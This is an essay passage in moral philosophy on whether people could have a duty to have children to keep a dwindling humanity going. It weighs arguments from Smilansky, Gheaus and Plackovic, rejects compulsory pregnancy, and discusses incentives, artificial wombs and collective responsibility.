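Smilansky (1995), in *Is There a Moral Obligation to Have Children?*, argues that many people are under some moral requirement to try to have and raise children. He thinks this is rarely a strict obligation, but that milder considerations often favour having children. Plackovic (2022), in *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate*, lists eight considerations that Smilansky raises. Some concern a person's own circle, such as a tacit promise to a spouse or the expectations of relatives. Others concern society's need for new citizens to run its institutions and for enough workers to keep its economy and services going.

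Smilansky uses extreme cases to argue that such considerations could sometimes amount to a duty to have children. One case involves the end of the world, and in another, Holocaust survivors expect their families to continue, as a moral victory over the Nazis. Plackovic thinks these cases establish only a duty to have at least one child when refusing would cause great harm or be a comparably serious moral failure.

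Even that may be too much. The survivors' hope deserves deep respect and could be a powerful reason to have a child. But a woman who had survived a concentration camp and couldn't face raising a child would surely have done nothing wrong by not having one.

In *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?*, Gheaus (2015) starts from the needs of people who already exist. She imagines a country where every household gets its water from a well. Volunteers have always dug and maintained the wells for a fair reward, but now nobody new wants the job. Unless the community acts, everyone will die of thirst in twenty years, including people who are now children. It seems clear that the community has to get some of its members to dig. Gheaus argues that people likewise have a collective responsibility to have enough children to prevent great harm from depopulation. She has in mind harm to the last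 few humans. As Nelson explains in *Permissible Progeny?*, they would need more and more care and company while fewer and fewer people were left to provide it.

This argument does not depend on humanity having value of its own. An obligation based on it could still keep humanity going, because the children who looked after today's adults would themselves grow old and need younger people.

However, this argument works only if people would otherwise go without things they need. Plackovic defends a duty like the one Gheaus describes, but he concedes that it would disappear if machines did most of the work and nobody had a strong enough complaint about the loss of other institutions. In 2022 he regarded this possibility as science fiction that nobody yet needed to consider. But it is the standard case here, in which AI systems grow the food and nurse the old. The best argument for a duty to have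 children therefore loses most of its force in the case where humanity is dying out. The last people would still need human company, but until very near the end they could provide it for each other.

### Whose body, and whose child?

Gheaus considers three objections to making people have children. Pregnancy endangers a woman's health and takes over her body for nine months. Raising a child leaves much less time for anything else a person wants to do. And parents might not love a child they had only out of duty.

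Plackovic compares pregnancy with military service. Most people accept that a country may conscript soldiers to defend it, even though they may die. He thinks healthy women ought to accept a normal pregnancy if it is less dangerous than the disaster it helps to prevent. He agrees that this would burden women more than men. But he replies that an army also takes only fit people, and we think it should pay them for serving rather than stop conscripting them.

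Comparing a duty to have children with military conscription overlooks how little one pregnancy achieves. A recruit can be at the front within months, but a baby needs nearly twenty years before it can do work such as digging a well, and will then do only a tiny share of it. Conscription also exposes a person's body to injury, but compulsory pregnancy uses the body itself, as a hospital would if it ordered someone to give up a kidney.

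Compensation also does not settle who should have the children. Plackovic imagines two couples, the Goods and the Bads, who will starve unless they have three children between them to work their land. The Bads drink heavily and would be violent parents. He concludes that the Goods should raise all three and the Bads should compensate them. In general, he thinks the duty should fall on people who can have children, would raise them well and would sacrifice the least.

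This may be fair between two couples who have agreed not to let each other starve. In a country of millions, officials would have to judge who would make a good parent and how much each person would mind becoming one. A patient, kind woman who wanted to spend her life playing the cello might be obliged to have a child, while her bad-tempered neighbour would only have to pay money.

The remaining objection is that people would be creating a child for the sake of the species, when Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Plackovic replies that parents can have a child partly for society's benefit and still love it for its own sake. Nelson describes a similar argument by the political theorists Steven Lecce and Erik Magnusson about "saviour siblings", children conceived to provide tissue for a sick brother or sister. Lecce and Magnusson think the parents' motive should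 not concern the state unless it predicts how they will care for the child. One way to test the motive is to imagine that births recover during the pregnancy, so humanity no longer needs this child. Parents who would then lose interest in the child were treating it merely as a means.

A single transplant may save a sibling, but one more generation will not save humanity unless its members also have children. If a girl's parents and teachers keep pressing her to become a mother, they treat her as a means of continuing the species. They should leave her free to decide, but she may then choose not to have children, and the effort to save humanity may end with her.

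### The reluctant parent and the last generation

Contractualists would compare the strongest individual objections to different principles. A rule that everyone who can have a child must do so is easy to reject, because it would apply even to a woman who might die from pregnancy. Under a better rule, if the last people would otherwise go without food or care, those who would lose least should have one child each, and everyone else should help with the burdens.

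In a world without machines, this milder rule has a good deal in its favour. An old woman starving in an empty city is much worse off than a healthy couple who are unenthusiastic about parenthood but have plenty of help, so the couple might act wrongly by refusing. It would not follow that anyone may force them. As Plackovic says, a person who could easily save a drowning man ought to do so, but a bystander may not push her into the water.

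In the standard case, the old woman has food and care, and her loneliness and grief probably weigh less than the unwanted parenthood that the rule would impose on the couple. The rule would also only postpone the burden, because some generation has to be the last. If humanity ends a thousand years later, somebody else will be just as lonely, and more than thirty generations of reluctant parents will have raised children they did not want. Those thousand years may be well worth having for other reasons, but a contractualist can't count them as part of the old woman's complaint.

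### What people could ask of each other

Even if there is a reason to preserve humanity, it could justify something less demanding than a duty to have children. The table lists five demands, from least to most stringent. Persuasion ranks as more stringent than payment because appealing to people's conscience implies that they should have different aims, whereas paying them does not.

| Demand | Who bears the burden | Could a reason to preserve humanity justify it? |
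|---|---|---|
| Not hindering people who want children | Governments, employers and neighbours | Yes, though people owe each other this anyway |
| Sharing the costs of raising children | Taxpayers, including those without children | Yes |
| Paying people to have children | Taxpayers, and anyone who can't afford to refuse | Yes, if people can comfortably refuse |
| Persuading people to have children | People who would prefer not to | Yes, if the persuasion is honest |
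| Compelling people to have children | People who do not want them, especially women | No |

Gheaus notes that we could understand the right to parent as a negative right, which protects capable would-be parents from interference, or as a positive one. The negative right is enough to rule out firing pregnant workers or banning births, whether or not humanity is worth preserving.

**Sharing costs.** Narveson thinks people should have children if they want them and can afford them, which suggests that parents should pay for their own. But if humanity's survival is valuable, parents are helping to provide something that the childless also have reason to want. Nelson suggests that if people generally have an interest in not being the last generation, fairness requires them to share the costs of birth and childcare. In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs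 of Children*, Olsaretti observes that theorists of equality usually take population size as given. That assumption would be hard to defend in a society that was dying out.

Countries could also owe each other a share of these costs. Plackovic argues that a country takes advantage of others if it keeps its institutions going through immigration without compensating the countries that raised the immigrants.

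Gheaus thinks that if people stopped having children, governments could legitimately offer incentives to have them. The size of the incentive matters, because a bonus for parents can work like a fine for everyone else. If a government taxes every adult an extra $2,000 a year and refunds the money to parents, it takes as much from the childless as a $2,000 annual fine would. Few people would have an unwanted child to save $2,000 a year, but if the sum were $50,000, many would have no real choice.

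An honest campaign to persuade people to have children could draw on Smilansky's milder considerations. It could also use the philosopher Peter Fosl's answer to a reader who asked whether it would be unethical for everyone to choose sterilisation. Fosl (2007) sees nothing good or bad in the mere existence of our species, but says that our existence makes art, science, virtue and much else possible. He thinks we generally ought to sustain good things, at least if we can do so without undermining something of greater value.

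The campaign should not promise people they will love being parents. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work Nelson discusses, argues that having a child is so transformative that nobody can rationally decide beforehand whether to do it. Meena Krishnamurthy replies that people can still decide based on their ethical values, and an honest campaign would appeal to those values. It would also have to admit that one more child would make almost no difference to whether humanity survives.

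Gheaus does not rule out coercing people to have children. She says it would have a significant moral downside, but that none of the arguments against it seems decisive. However, she is concerned with preventing great harm to people, which is a much stronger ground for coercion than humanity's own value. Fosl's condition also counts against coercion, because a government that forced women to bear children would undermine something at least as important as what it was trying to save.

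Compulsion would probably also have to be permanent, because if people had children only when the law required it, the law would have to bind each new generation too. The species would survive, but it is hard to see this as the flourishing humanity that Frick wants to preserve.

### Artificial wombs and machine childcare

According to Nelson, Gheaus thinks any duty to have children depends on ectogenesis, the growth of a baby entirely outside the body. She considers it too great an intrusion for someone to carry and deliver a child against their will.

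Ectogenesis is a long way off. Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026) describes a device that a team in Perth, Australia, is testing on sheep. It connects to the umbilical cord, and the fetus's own heart pumps blood through it. The team hopes to give premature babies another three or four weeks of growth, at most a tenth of a normal pregnancy. Its leader, Matt Kemp, thinks hospitals are at least 10 to 15 years from using the device. Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026) reports that the fetaLife project in Barcelona has built a prototype that can support experimental fetuses for 21 days.

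Other researchers are studying the beginning of pregnancy. TechNews' *史丹佛科學家打造體外子宮，助攻不孕醫學研究* (2026) reports that scientists at Stanford have built a three-dimensional model of the womb's lining and used it to watch human embryos implant. They aim to understand infertility, not to grow babies. None of these projects would replace pregnancy between implantation and the earliest point at which a premature baby can survive.

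A complete artificial womb would remove the objection about pregnancy and much of the extra burden on women, though someone would still have to provide the eggs and raise the child. Gheaus thinks a duty to raise children would be more plausible if society shared that work more widely, and machines might take on part of it. But in a survey Adserà cites, AI researchers expected people to keep doing most caring work for at least the next decade.

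If machines eventually did most of the work, a duty to have children would be far less burdensome, but also less necessary. More people might want children, and 500 births a year would need only a few hundred willing couples. If too few couples were willing, a government might be tempted to have machines grow and raise children without parents. No adult would then have to give up a career or go through a pregnancy, but the children would be harmed if they grew up without love. Gheaus's worry about unloved children would therefore become the main objection to keeping humanity going this way.

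### A failure without a culprit

A society might make every demand in the table except compulsion, helping parents generously and arguing its case honestly, and people might think it over and still decide against children. Parfit imagined a case in which everyone chooses a childless life of a thousand years, and asked, "Would we have acted wrongly?" The "we" could mean each person separately or everyone together, and the answers may differ.

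Suppose a walker dies on a night when every member of the mountain rescue team has a good excuse for not going out. Some have flu, some are snowed in and one is with her child in hospital. The death is terrible, but neither the volunteers nor the team did anything wrong.

On another night, all thirty volunteers are fit and at home. Each correctly believes that nobody else is going, and one person searching alone could not save the walker, so each seems justified in staying at home. Yet together they let a man die whom they could easily have saved. Some philosophers would say that the team acted wrongly although no member did. Others would blame individual members for not telephoning the rest.

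People in the standard case resemble these thirty volunteers in that no one person could save humanity by having a child, although enough of them together could. But each would have to give up far more than an evening, and eight billion people can't all contact one another to find out who is willing. So it is hard to accuse them of a collective wrong, however much we regret the result.

Blaming people collectively for letting humanity end becomes more plausible as the population shrinks. The last few hundred people, if they lived near one another, could meet, find out whether anyone wanted a child, and promise to help raise it. None of them would have a duty to volunteer. But if several of them would gladly have become parents with that help and nobody called a meeting, the group would have let humanity end through carelessness. If they met and nobody wanted a child, they would lose something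 of great value, but nobody would have acted wrongly.
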